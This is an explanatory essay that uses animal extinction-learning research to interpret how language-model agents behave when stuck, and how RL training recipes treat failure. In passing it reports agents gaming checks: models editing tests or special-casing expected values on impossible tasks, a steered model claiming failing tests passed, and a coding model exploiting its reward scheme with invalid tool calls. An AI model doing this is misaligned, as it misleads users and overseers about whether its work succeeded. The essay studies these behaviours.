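# Extinction Bursts and Frustration in Animal Learning as an Analogy for Stuck Language-Model Agents

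## What are extinction and learned helplessness, and what is a stuck agent?

In the psychology of learning, extinction means no longer rewarding an action that used to earn a reward. The term also refers to the action gradually becoming rarer as a result. Learned helplessness is a failure to learn to escape or solve something after the subject has experienced outcomes it could not control. Psychologists developed both ideas through experiments on laboratory animals, chiefly rats, pigeons and dogs.

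A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues further commands until it finishes a task. When nothing it does succeeds, it may retry the same command over and over, write despairing text, cheat or stop. It is unclear whether terms from animal-learning research fit this behavior, though they come readily to mind.

### A rat and a coding agent

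In *The Behavior of Organisms*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1938) described four rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Each had received food for about 100 presses. The next day, Skinner disconnected the device that dropped the pellets, so the lever still moved and its presses were recorded, but no food came. When the first press brought no food, the rats pressed again at once, and for a short time they pressed fast. Then they slowed down in waves, pausing between new runs of pressing. By the end of an hour, they were pressing at roughly the rate of a rat that had never received food from a lever.

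*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) seems to put coding agents in the same position. It takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and, in one version, adds a test that contradicts one of the originals. If the original test requires a function to return 4 for the input 2, the new one requires 5, so no program can pass both without cheating. The agent may submit up to ten times, and after each failure it receives a message about the tests that failed. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, "passed" 54% of the contradictory bug-fixing tasks, using methods such as editing the tests against instructions or writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the value it requires.

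In both cases, a kind of action that used to work fails repeatedly. But Skinner's rats could press the lever whenever they liked or leave it alone, and Skinner measured their rate of pressing. Zhong and colleagues fixed the number of turns in advance, so an agent in their set-up cannot show unusual persistence by submitting an eleventh time. It also cannot submit in a rapid burst, because the surrounding software sets the pace. To compare the two, we first have to decide what in the agent's record corresponds to a rate.

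### The vocabulary of the animal laboratory

A lever press is an operant response, meaning an action whose frequency depends on its consequences. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the action it follows more frequent. For example, one of Skinner's slower rats first pressed the lever five minutes into the session, and its next three presses came after gaps of about 51, 47 and 25 minutes, although each press brought food. After the fourth press, the gaps shrank to 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds.

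Although the definition of a reinforcer can look circular, Skinner argued that it is not, because experimenters observe which stimuli raise the rate of responding and classify them accordingly. Good news such as the output "all tests passed" is therefore a reinforcer for an agent only if it makes the preceding action more frequent.

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had already extinguished salivation in dogs by repeating a signal for food without the food when Skinner, in the 1930s, began to study extinction in actions that animals perform freely. Skinner got there partly by accident. He recalled in *A Case History in Scientific Method* that his food magazine sometimes jammed, and that he treated the resulting curves as a defect before he began to disconnect the magazine on purpose. A shortage of food pellets, which he made himself, led to another discovery. One Saturday he worked out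 that his supply would run out by Monday morning, so he rewarded only one press a minute. The pellets lasted, and each rat settled to a fairly steady rate of pressing.

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses the reinforcer follows. Every response is reinforced under continuous reinforcement, none under extinction, and only some under intermittent schedules. For example, a fixed-interval schedule reinforces the first response after a set time, and a fixed-ratio schedule reinforces each response that completes a set count.

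Learned helplessness is an animal's failure to learn a new task that it could solve, after it has experienced outcomes it could not control. In the 1960s experiments that gave the effect its name, dogs first received electric shocks that they could not stop. The experimenters later moved them to a box where jumping a barrier would end the shock, and many of the dogs failed to learn to jump. In extinction, by contrast, the animal loses something it used to earn. To show that the lack of control causes the failure, and not the shocks themselves, an experimenter needs a yoked design, in which two animals receive the same shocks but only one can turn them off.

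Five effects from this literature have tempting counterparts in agents:

- An extinction burst is a temporary rise in a response above its reinforced level, soon after extinction begins.
- Behaviour becomes more variable early in extinction, as the animal turns to actions other than the one that used to pay.
- In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, responses that earned a reward only sometimes take longer to extinguish than responses that earned it every time.
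- Frustration, in the theory of the psychologist Abram Amsel, is the aversive, energising reaction to missing an expected reward, and animals in this condition may attack a bystander.
- Learned helplessness appears when an animal with a history of uncontrollable outcomes fails to learn a response that would now work.

Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, group the burst, the variability and the longer persistence together as "amplifications" of behaviour. They argue that all three make sense in the wild, where food runs out in one place and turns up in another, so an animal benefits from trying harder or trying something else before it leaves. Extinction is very similar in mammals, birds, fish, honeybees and molluscs, so it is reasonable to wonder about artificial learners too. But the resemblance could be limited to behaviour,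 since natural selection and a training algorithm might both favour persistence because it often works, yet produce it through quite different mechanisms.

### Making and running a language-model agent

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the several stages of training an agent. Developers first pretrain the model by training it to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. A model that does this well can continue almost any kind of human document, including a furious bug report or a novel about a man who gives up. After that, in post-training, developers train the model on example requests with good answers written by people, and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer.

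Reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable outcome brings the model closer to the rat. Here the model acts as a policy, the rule, held in its numerical weights, that gives the probability of each action in each context. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ of the state of its environment sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The action may be plain text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, or a command that runs a program or edits a file. The environment then moves to a new state. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as one amount for completing the task, possibly a smaller amount for a step of progress, and zero otherwise. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total

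Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In coding tasks the check is often whether a set of automatic tests passes. An update to the weights (usually by a method known as policy gradient) makes actions from well-rewarded attempts more probable.

A model trained for reasoning in the standard way has had no particular reason to stop. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Quit* that this training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so an honest admission of defeat gets the same reward as a confident wrong answer.

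Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, defined learning as a change in the probability of a response. He used the rate of responding because nobody can observe the probability itself. A language model's policy is a set of such probabilities. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by running the same model from the same point a hundred times and counting what it does, which no one can do with a rat.

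The analogy weakens once developers deploy the agent. An hour of pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward changes the rat, but a deployed model's weights ordinarily stay fixed, even through an hour of failing tests. The agent runs in a loop of actions and observations, and the software adds each new command and result to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step. If the tenth attempt differs systematically from the first, the difference has to come from the context, which now contains nine failures, or from changes the agent has made to its environment.

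### Kinds of stuck task

A stuck agent is one that keeps acting on a task without making progress, whether or not the task has a solution. The sensible response depends on why the agent is failing.

Some tasks are impossible, such as those with contradictory tests in the work of Zhong and colleagues. For the bug-fixing tasks, they checked the contradiction by confirming that even the original, correct repair failed the altered tests. Other tasks are impossible only because the agent lacks a capability they require. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents frequently continued with such tasks anyway, though GPT-5.5 did so less than some other models.

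Other tasks have a solution that the model can't find. Guan and colleagues studied number puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They asked a model each question several times and classed the question as solvable for that model if it answered correctly more than half the time. Without special instructions, the models almost never declined to answer, however hard the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1, for example, once wrote an expression equal to 0.6 and claimed that it equaled 0.3. An agent can therefore be stuck even when its output looks like a correct answer.

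The cut-off at one half is rather strict on persistence. If a model solves a task on 30% of independent tries, the rule classes the task as beyond the model, yet the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Retrying is then the right policy if a reliable test can identify the success. Tries within a single context are not independent, because each one follows a record of the earlier ones, so the true figure could be much lower. On an impossible task, the chance stays at zero however many times the model tries.

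Finally, the agent may have solved the task and had its solution wrongly rejected. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the company's audit of 27.6% of the tasks in a widely used coding benchmark, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that reject correct programs, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also has problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

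Skinner's rat is most like the agent whose solution is wrongly rejected. The rat pressed the lever properly, as it had the day before, but the food magazine had jammed. A task beyond the model's ability is more like a lever too stiff for the rat to move, and contradictory tests are like a lever that was never connected to a magazine. An experiment that pools these tasks and reports how "agents under failure" behave mixes procedures that an animal laboratory would keep separate. The agent may have little evidence to tell these cases apart, because its context can contain the same message in each case that the tests failed.

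### What it would take for the analogy to hold

A looping agent resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever, but so does a web page that keeps reloading, so similar behavior alone doesn't make the analogy useful. The claim worth testing is that an effect found in animals also occurs in agents, with the same trigger, time course and response to intervention. Any of these three could differ between animals and agents.

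Anselme and Güntürkün report that extinction bursts mostly follow continuous reinforcement, and that animals used to frequent unrewarded trials do not show them. If an agent's retries increase as much after a failure when its earlier attempts mostly failed as when they all succeeded, then something other than the loss of a dependable reward is driving the retries, perhaps a tendency to copy whatever the context already contains.

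Comparing how two behaviours change over time can show that they are different even when their triggers seem to match. Skinner put one of his rats back in the box two days after extinction, with no food from the lever in between, and it began pressing many times faster than it had at the end of extinction. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. An agent that has stopped trying will also start again if someone opens a new session. But the rat recovers only partially, and less with each repetition, while the agent recovers fully every time because the new context holds no trace of the failures and the weights never changed.

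Intervention matters most for despairing text, because a model that writes of going in circles may be reproducing what human programmers write in the same spot. The text alone doesn't show whether any internal state lies behind it or affects what the agent does next. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) took a better approach in *Breaking Bad*. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and used the difference between the average internal activity on the two sets as a measure of "task badness". The measure rose when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, levelling off at around ten failures. It showed no comparable rise when they changed the duration of the test run, another number in the same sentence.

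They then altered the activity directly. On one impossible coding task, the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39%, and in the runs without cheating, the model kept submitting honest fixes until it had no submissions left. This is good evidence that the internal state affects how long that model persists before it cheats. However, the natural rise before a cheat was only about a tenth the size of the artificial change, and in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure did not separate runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. Doubling the subtraction eliminated cheating in Qwen, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, which a count of cheats alone would miss.

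Connecting Qwen's behavior to a rat's would still require an intervention whose effect on animals is already known. Anselme and Güntürkün mention a candidate, which is to provide an alternative source of reward. When an animal has one, the extinction burst disappears.

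## When does reinforcement stop for a language-model agent?

When Skinner disconnected the food magazine, he knew exactly when reinforcement had ended. That moment is harder to identify for a language-model agent. A failed test resembles a missing food pellet, but the agent receives it only as text. The agent was shaped by a reward, a number that a training program used to adjust the weights and that the agent may never have read. Whether an agent can undergo extinction depends on where that number is sent and on what happens to the weights once it stays at zero.

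### Matching the parts of the experiment

The table matches each part of an animal experiment to its counterpart for an agent in training and in deployment, when people use the agent for their own work. "None" means the part has no counterpart.

| Animal experiment | Agent in training | Agent in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Response, such as a lever press | An action, such as a command, an edit or a submitted answer | The same |
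| Rate of responding | Probability of the action in a given context | The same |
| Reinforcer, such as food | A reward, often one number at the end of an attempt, which changes the weights | None, in the ordinary case |
| Deprivation, such as hunger | None | None |
| Signal, such as a light that is on while pressing pays | Instructions, error messages and test results in the context | The same |
| Session in the box | An episode: one attempt at a task from start to finish | One run, from the request until the agent stops |
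| What the subject carries into the next session | Changed weights | None, unless the software saves notes or files |
| Start of extinction | An action that used to earn reward stops earning it | None: failure messages may start, but there was no reward to remove |

Experimenters keep rats hungry so that food works as a reinforcer, and they can vary the hunger from day to day. Developers could multiply every reward by ten, but that would change the size of the training updates, not the agent's condition while it works. The group-relative training methods now in common use rescale rewards, so with them the multiplication would have no effect.

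An animal's experimental session is also a poor match for a language model's training episode. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses records of nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave rewards. Once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards in its last 15 choices, the rewards moved to the other spout. This happened three times in a session of roughly 100 choices. The paper treats a session as one episode of reinforcement learning, so a mouse relearns the task several times within an episode, while a language model's weights change only between episodes.

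*Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) concludes from such differences that present training methods resemble evolution more than operant conditioning. These methods need very many episodes and produce brittle behaviour. For example, a program that had learned the video game Breakout failed when someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Brittleness is more typical of game-playing networks than of today's language models, which cope with many unfamiliar tasks, but present methods still need very many episodes.

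### Training, context and deployment

Extinction might occur in training, while the weights are changing. If developers repair a faulty test that has been letting wrong programs pass, a kind of action that used to earn reward now earns none. This is close to what Skinner did when he stopped rewarding a rat's lever presses, but the timing differs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a widely used method that gives all the text a model writes during an attempt the same credit, based on the final answer. If an agent calls a tool, gets an error and calls again, both calls become more probable when the attempt ends well and less probable when it ends badly. The weights don't change between the failed call and the retry, whereas a rat's first unrewarded press has already affected the rat by the time it presses again.

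Extinction might also occur within a single context, where the weights stay fixed while the record of failures grows. Failure messages could affect the agent the way missing food affects a rat, or they could act as a signal, like the light above the lever. Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities.

A deployed agent ordinarily receives no reward or weight update, so there is nothing to extinguish. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases new weights for its Composer model as often as every five hours. Even so, a stuck agent runs on fixed weights throughout its session, and its failure affects a later version, combined with the results of many other users' sessions.

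### A value learner decays

Many models of animal choice store an expected reward, or value, for each option. After each trial the value V moves part of the way towards the reward R that the animal received:

V ← V + α(R − V),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* fits a version of this rule to monkeys' choices between objects. The version that fitted best also moved the value of the object the monkey had not chosen, in the opposite direction.

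Suppose the value V is 1, the learning rate α is 0.2, and the rewards stop. Each trial now adds 0.2(0 − V), so V falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, and is about 0.11 after ten trials. The largest drop comes at the first omitted reward. If the animal responds more when the value is higher, its responding also falls from that first omission, and no burst appears. To produce a burst, the rule needs an addition such as Amsel's energising frustration.

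Effort lowers the value at which the decline ends. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, each action has a cost c, and the value of an unrewarded action settles at −c, so an animal that learns this way ends up preferring to do nothing.

### A policy-gradient learner need not

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In its basic form, as Zhang and colleagues give it, the update after taking action a is proportional to

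(R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the action, b is a baseline, and ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more probable. R − b is the advantage. When it is positive, the update makes the action more probable, and when it is negative, less.

Suppose that after a failed test, an agent retries the same fix with probability 0.9 or switches to another with probability 0.1. So far retrying has earned a reward of 1 and switching 0, so the baseline, which is the average reward, is 0.9. If every reward then becomes 0, the advantage of either action is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

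Each action has a score, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Under that formula the retry logit changes by the advantage times (1 − 0.9) if the agent retried, and by the advantage times (0 − 0.9) if it switched. Leaving out the step size:

- after a retry, −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09;
- after a switch, −0.9 × −0.9 = +0.81.

The agent retries nine times out of ten, so the expected change is

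0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.

The probability of retrying often falls a little, when a retry fails, and occasionally rises a lot, when a switch fails and retrying looks better by comparison. With a step size of 1, it goes to about 0.88 after a failed retry and about 0.98 after a failed switch. A single learner's probability of retrying therefore drifts up and down, but on average these updates don't push it towards giving up the old response.

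The general formula is short. If p is the probability of retrying, the expected change in its logit is

p(1 − p)(reward for retrying − reward for switching).

The baseline cancels out, so the average change in the policy is driven by the difference between what the two actions earn. When both earn nothing, that difference is zero. Unlike a rat whose food stops, this learner is not systematically affected by the loss itself.

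A falling baseline doesn't help either. Some training programs estimate the expected reward with a second network, called a critic, which is a value learner. As its estimate decays towards zero, like V above, the advantages shrink and the policy stops changing wherever it happens to be, so the behaviour remains after the expectation has extinguished.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can greatly affect single runs, even though it doesn't change the average update. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat its last action, so it keeps trying others, while a low one makes it more likely to repeat that action even if it got no reward. In one test, one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, with the baseline set at −1. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the action that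 gave no reward. These runs used the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update, and the ordinary policy gradient is less prone to this problem. The result still shows that a learner can get stuck repeating an action that has never been rewarded.

Animals may follow the policy rule too, rather than the value rule. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares the two as accounts of how nine mice learned to collect a reward after a cue. With the same number of adjustable parameters, a policy learner fitted the mice significantly better than a value learner did. Bennett, Niv and Langdon, in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy optimisation as a minimal model of operant behaviour in general. However, the mouse data concern how a response is acquired, and rats do stop pressing a lever when the reward stops. If rats learn by adjusting a policy, something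 must break the tie between pressing and other unrewarded actions. Candidates include the effort of pressing and the rat's option to groom, sniff or rest instead.

### What breaks the tie

For an agent in training, the simplest way to break a tie between retrying and switching is to penalize each retry. If the penalty is 0.1 and switching has none, the expected change in the retry logit is 0.09 × (−0.1) = −0.009 per step, which is small but always in the same direction. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, includes such a penalty, based on response length. A response can run to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) without penalty, after which the penalty grows to a full point at 20,480.

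Rewarding an alternative has a stronger effect. If switching starts to bring a reward of 1, the logit of retrying changes by an expected −0.09 per step. But this change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of retrying, so it shrinks as the habit strengthens. At p = 0.999, the same reward changes the logit by only about −0.001 per step, because the agent hardly ever tries the alternative. Admitting failure could serve as the alternative, but it usually brings no reward either.

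Training programs often include terms unrelated to success. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents in small games and a simulated web shop, gave this bonus a weight of 0.001. In the worked example, that would lower the retry logit by about 0.0002 per step, and the logit would stop falling at even odds, well short of extinction. *RAGEN* also deducted 0.1 for badly formatted responses, so a well-formatted failure scores higher than a badly formatted one. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for varied answers, so attempts can differ in reward even when all are right or all are wrong.

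A penalty for diverging from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, pulls each probability back towards its earlier level. Of these terms, it matches Skinner's curves most closely, since his rats ended up pressing the lever about as often as rats that had never earned food. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model trained for long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

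Cursor's training of Composer accidentally favoured one kind of failure over another. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt risked a negative reward, while an invalid call received no reward or penalty. Composer began to make invalid calls on such tasks, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues describe the behaviour as deliberate, but the reward scheme explains it without any intention, because penalising one action and ignoring another makes the ignored action more probable.

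### When every attempt fails

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's own attempts at the same task. The training program samples a group of G attempts, scores them, and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, programs either add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero, and the advantages are zero either way. They are also zero if failures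 score −1 instead of 0. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proves this and uses it to justify leaving such tasks out of training. *ExTra* (2026) proves the same result and notes that only a penalty for moving away from the reference model, if there is one, still acts on the weights.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of successes in a group of G attempts. In a group of eight, this is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one and zero for none.

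Suppose a task that the model has always solved suddenly becomes impossible. In the next group every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. GRPO computes its baseline from the current group alone, whereas the worked example still had a baseline of 0.9 from earlier rewards. Nothing in GRPO's training rule therefore corresponds to Amsel's frustration, which requires an expectation of reward built up from earlier successes.

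The model's behaviour on the impossible task may still change, because the same weights serve every task. Training on solvable tasks updates those weights, which can improve or worsen that behaviour as a side effect.

Groups of this kind are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is all right or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts, that probability is 19% for a task the model solves 10% of the time and 72% for one it solves 2% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training.

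### What training recipes do with such groups

The best-known remedy is to discard these groups. *DAPO* keeps sampling until every task in the batch has both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to the rest of its recipe raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The filter checks only correctness, so it also removes groups in which the length penalty would have separated long failures from short ones. Wang and colleagues filter agent tasks more strictly, by default keeping only the quarter whose rewards vary most. In one of their games, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed a collapse in training from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) identifies the same kind of zero-variance tasks in the training of tool-using agents.

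Such a filter removes any task on which the model always fails from training, whereas Skinner's rats spent an hour with a lever that no longer delivered food.

Other researchers object that the filter discards the tasks a model could learn most from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and gives hard problems more attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but enlarges the advantage of rare correct answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that the share of tasks with no correct attempt correlates with lower performance across checkpoints (−0.86). But a weaker model fails more tasks anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the lost updates hurt performance. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists further fixes, including a method that computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token.

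*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) comes closest to restoring extinction. It drops the group average and gives every success +1 and every failure −1, so a group of failures pushes the policy away from what it just tried. The paper proves that, on average, these pushes raise the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. But the average push depends on how much a change in the policy would change the chance of success. On an impossible task that chance is zero under any policy, so the pushes cancel on average, just as they did between retrying and switching. The method can therefore help a model learn a hard task, but it doesn't systematically train the model to stop working on an impossible one.

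### A learned policy for after failure

There is a stronger case for the analogy in training episodes where a failure is followed by a success, which are common. An agent runs the tests, sees that three failed, edits the code, runs them again and gets a reward. The update then makes the whole sequence more probable, including whatever the agent did just after reading the failure message. Over many episodes, training can select a policy for responding to failure, and that policy persists in deployment, where the weights are fixed and there is no reward. If trying harder after a failure tended to lead to reward in training, the agent will try harder in deployment. In animal-learning terms, the failure message would be a signal that controls a response, like the light above the lever.

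Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning helped a small model, Qwen3-4B, mainly after errors, even though the training rewarded only complete attempts. They placed the model in identical situations before and after training, sampled 16 actions from each version and scored them. The trained version had the better next action in only 46.8% of situations on a multi-turn programming benchmark and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid. When they inserted a wrong action just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From those points, the trained version also finished more of the tasks than the original version, 38.5% against 22.9% in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake. The study covered only one small model on two tasks, and it measured how well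 the model recovered, not how long or how hard it tried.

Developers can also train for this on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave another Qwen3-4B model up to three episodes at the same task. After a failed episode, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong before trying again. Success in a later episode also earned credit for the earlier ones. On the game MineSweeper, the trained model solved 44.1% of tasks within one attempt and 74.4% within three. The best model with ordinary training started higher, at 52.0%, but reached only 55.1%. The weights were fixed during these tests, so the first model gained more because it had learned to use a record of its failures. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the final episode's reward as the training objective, so an early defeat need not lower the agent's reward if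 it helps the agent win later.

Ordinary training does not reliably teach a model to respond sensibly to failure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, observed that smaller models often repeat an invalid tool call after an error. They turned failed attempts into new training tasks by adding a diagnosis of the error and sampling several recoveries from that point. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) describes a similar method that restarts a failed attempt from the turn where it went wrong.

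Training can even make retrying less likely. The models in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* were more likely to call a tool after a failed call than after a successful one, and they retried more in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. When such an attempt is grouped with some correct ones, training lowers the probability of every retry in it, including those that worked. In one training run, the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a comparison model without tools, while its tool calls failed more often. Whether an agent learns to persist therefore depends partly on how the developers assign credit, which has no obvious parallel in the rat experiments.

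If failure messages act as signals, their form should matter as well as the failure they report. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models by keeping the error text the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. Putting it in a new user message, while keeping the failed exchange in the conversation, raised success after explicit errors on one benchmark by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. A second benchmark of 24 tasks showed no measurable gain. Removing the failed exchange made Llama models stop when they should have continued. The tool call had failed in every version, so the failure alone cannot explain the differences.

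### Reward shown in the context

Some researchers propose that a model can learn by reinforcement while it reads, without any change to its weights. If so, a stuck agent might undergo extinction within a single run.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, present evidence for this in-context reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4.1 a task, put its answer and a score into the prompt, and asked again, up to 50 times. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the model solved 90% of the problems. Picking the best of many independent answers solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true results to pick. Performance dropped when they replaced every score with zero. They also examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text influences the next word, in a different model, Qwen3-32B. Of the heads examined, 29.1% responded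 differently to high-scoring and low-scoring answers, compared with 5% expected by chance.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) left a model's earlier attempts in the prompt but reversed the scores, so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts almost as much with reversed scores, random scores or no scores as it did with true ones. The researchers then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts. Improvement depended on correct scores in only 14 of 360 pairings of a model with a programming task.

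The measurements of copying bear most directly on stuck agents. With no earlier attempts in its prompt, Qwen-3.5-9B produced a program matching one in a stored set 16.3% of the time. Showing it the set with true scores raised this to 30.5%. Labelling every program a failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. The scores affected copying in the direction reinforcement learning predicts, but much less than the presence of the programs did. Unrewarded presses eventually make a rat press less often, whereas a record of failed attempts made the model more likely to repeat them.

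When written notes on the earlier attempts replaced the programs themselves, copying fell to about 12%. Similarly, the agent trained by Jiang and colleagues solved 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks when it kept only its reflections and 74.4% when it also kept the failed attempts.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because GPT-4.1 is probably much larger than the models Kwon and colleagues used, and they say they did not test very large models or models trained to use rewards in context. But reversing the scores is a stricter control than setting them all to zero, and improvement that persists after the reversal cannot come from the scores. For the smaller models, at least, imitation explains the gains better than reinforcement does.

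Simple choice tasks are a more familiar measure, because the researcher can change which option is rewarded while the model is choosing. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that models, like people, choose an option more often after it has brought a gain than after a loss, and that they rely heavily on the latest outcome. Models therefore seem sensitive to reward, but in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), where two options were rewarded equally often, they almost always began with the one labelled X, and occasional early wins kept them choosing it. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 points between runs, compared with 18 for people. A spread that wide means that many runs chose the same option almost every time.

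*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task in which the better option changed. One option gave a reward 80% of the time for 50 trials and then only 20% of the time, while the other did the opposite. Centaur switched weakly and erratically, and in some runs it never switched. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used another task in which rewards shifted suddenly, and found that GPT-5 held on to its current goal longer than people did, although people also held on too long. Both tasks offered a more rewarding alternative, which is the condition that should make an old response easiest to abandon.

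## Do animals and agents work harder when reward stops?

In an extinction burst, an animal that stops getting a reward responds faster than before, and only then slows down. Researchers who set out to count bursts found them in a minority of cases, and their counts depended on how they measured responding. Psychology textbooks still often describe the burst as the usual first reaction to a lost reward, and Skinner's rats seem to fit that description, since they pressed the lever fast for a short time after the food stopped. Anyone who looks for a burst in a language-model agent will meet the same difficulties, and also one that is worse for agents, because failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones whether or not the agent tries harder.

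### How common is the burst?

In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, Lerman and Iwata (1995) examined 113 data sets from applied research on extinction. The unwanted behaviour increased at first in 24% of them. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when therapists combined it with another procedure, such as rewarding a different behaviour.

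Later clinical figures are similar. *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst* (Katz, 2018) describes a follow-up in which Lerman, Iwata and Wallace applied the same rule to 41 cases of self-injury and found bursts in 16 (39%). Bursts were more common when self-injury had let the person escape something unpleasant (12 of 21 cases) than when it had brought attention or another social reward (4 of 17). Behaviorist Book Club's research summary *The extinction burst* reports that a 2024 study by Muething and colleagues found bursts in 24% of 108 clinical cases.

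These percentages alone don't show that losing the reward caused the bursts. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst if the behaviour in any of the first three treatment sessions exceeded its level in all of the last five sessions before treatment. If stopping the reward had no effect during those three sessions, and the behaviour simply varied from day to day, the highest of the eight sessions would be a treatment session with a probability of 3/8, or 37.5%. That is close to the 36% for extinction alone and the 39% for self-injury. The comparison is rough because extinction usually reduces the behaviour, which makes chance bursts rarer. The gap between 36% and 12% could also arise because the combined treatments reduced the behaviour sooner.

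Katz has other objections to the rule. Lerman and Iwata counted a person as showing a burst if any one of that person's data sets met the criterion, which probably inflates the total. The rule also counts a burst when responding falls in the first session and rises in the second, though that might be better described as spontaneous recovery.

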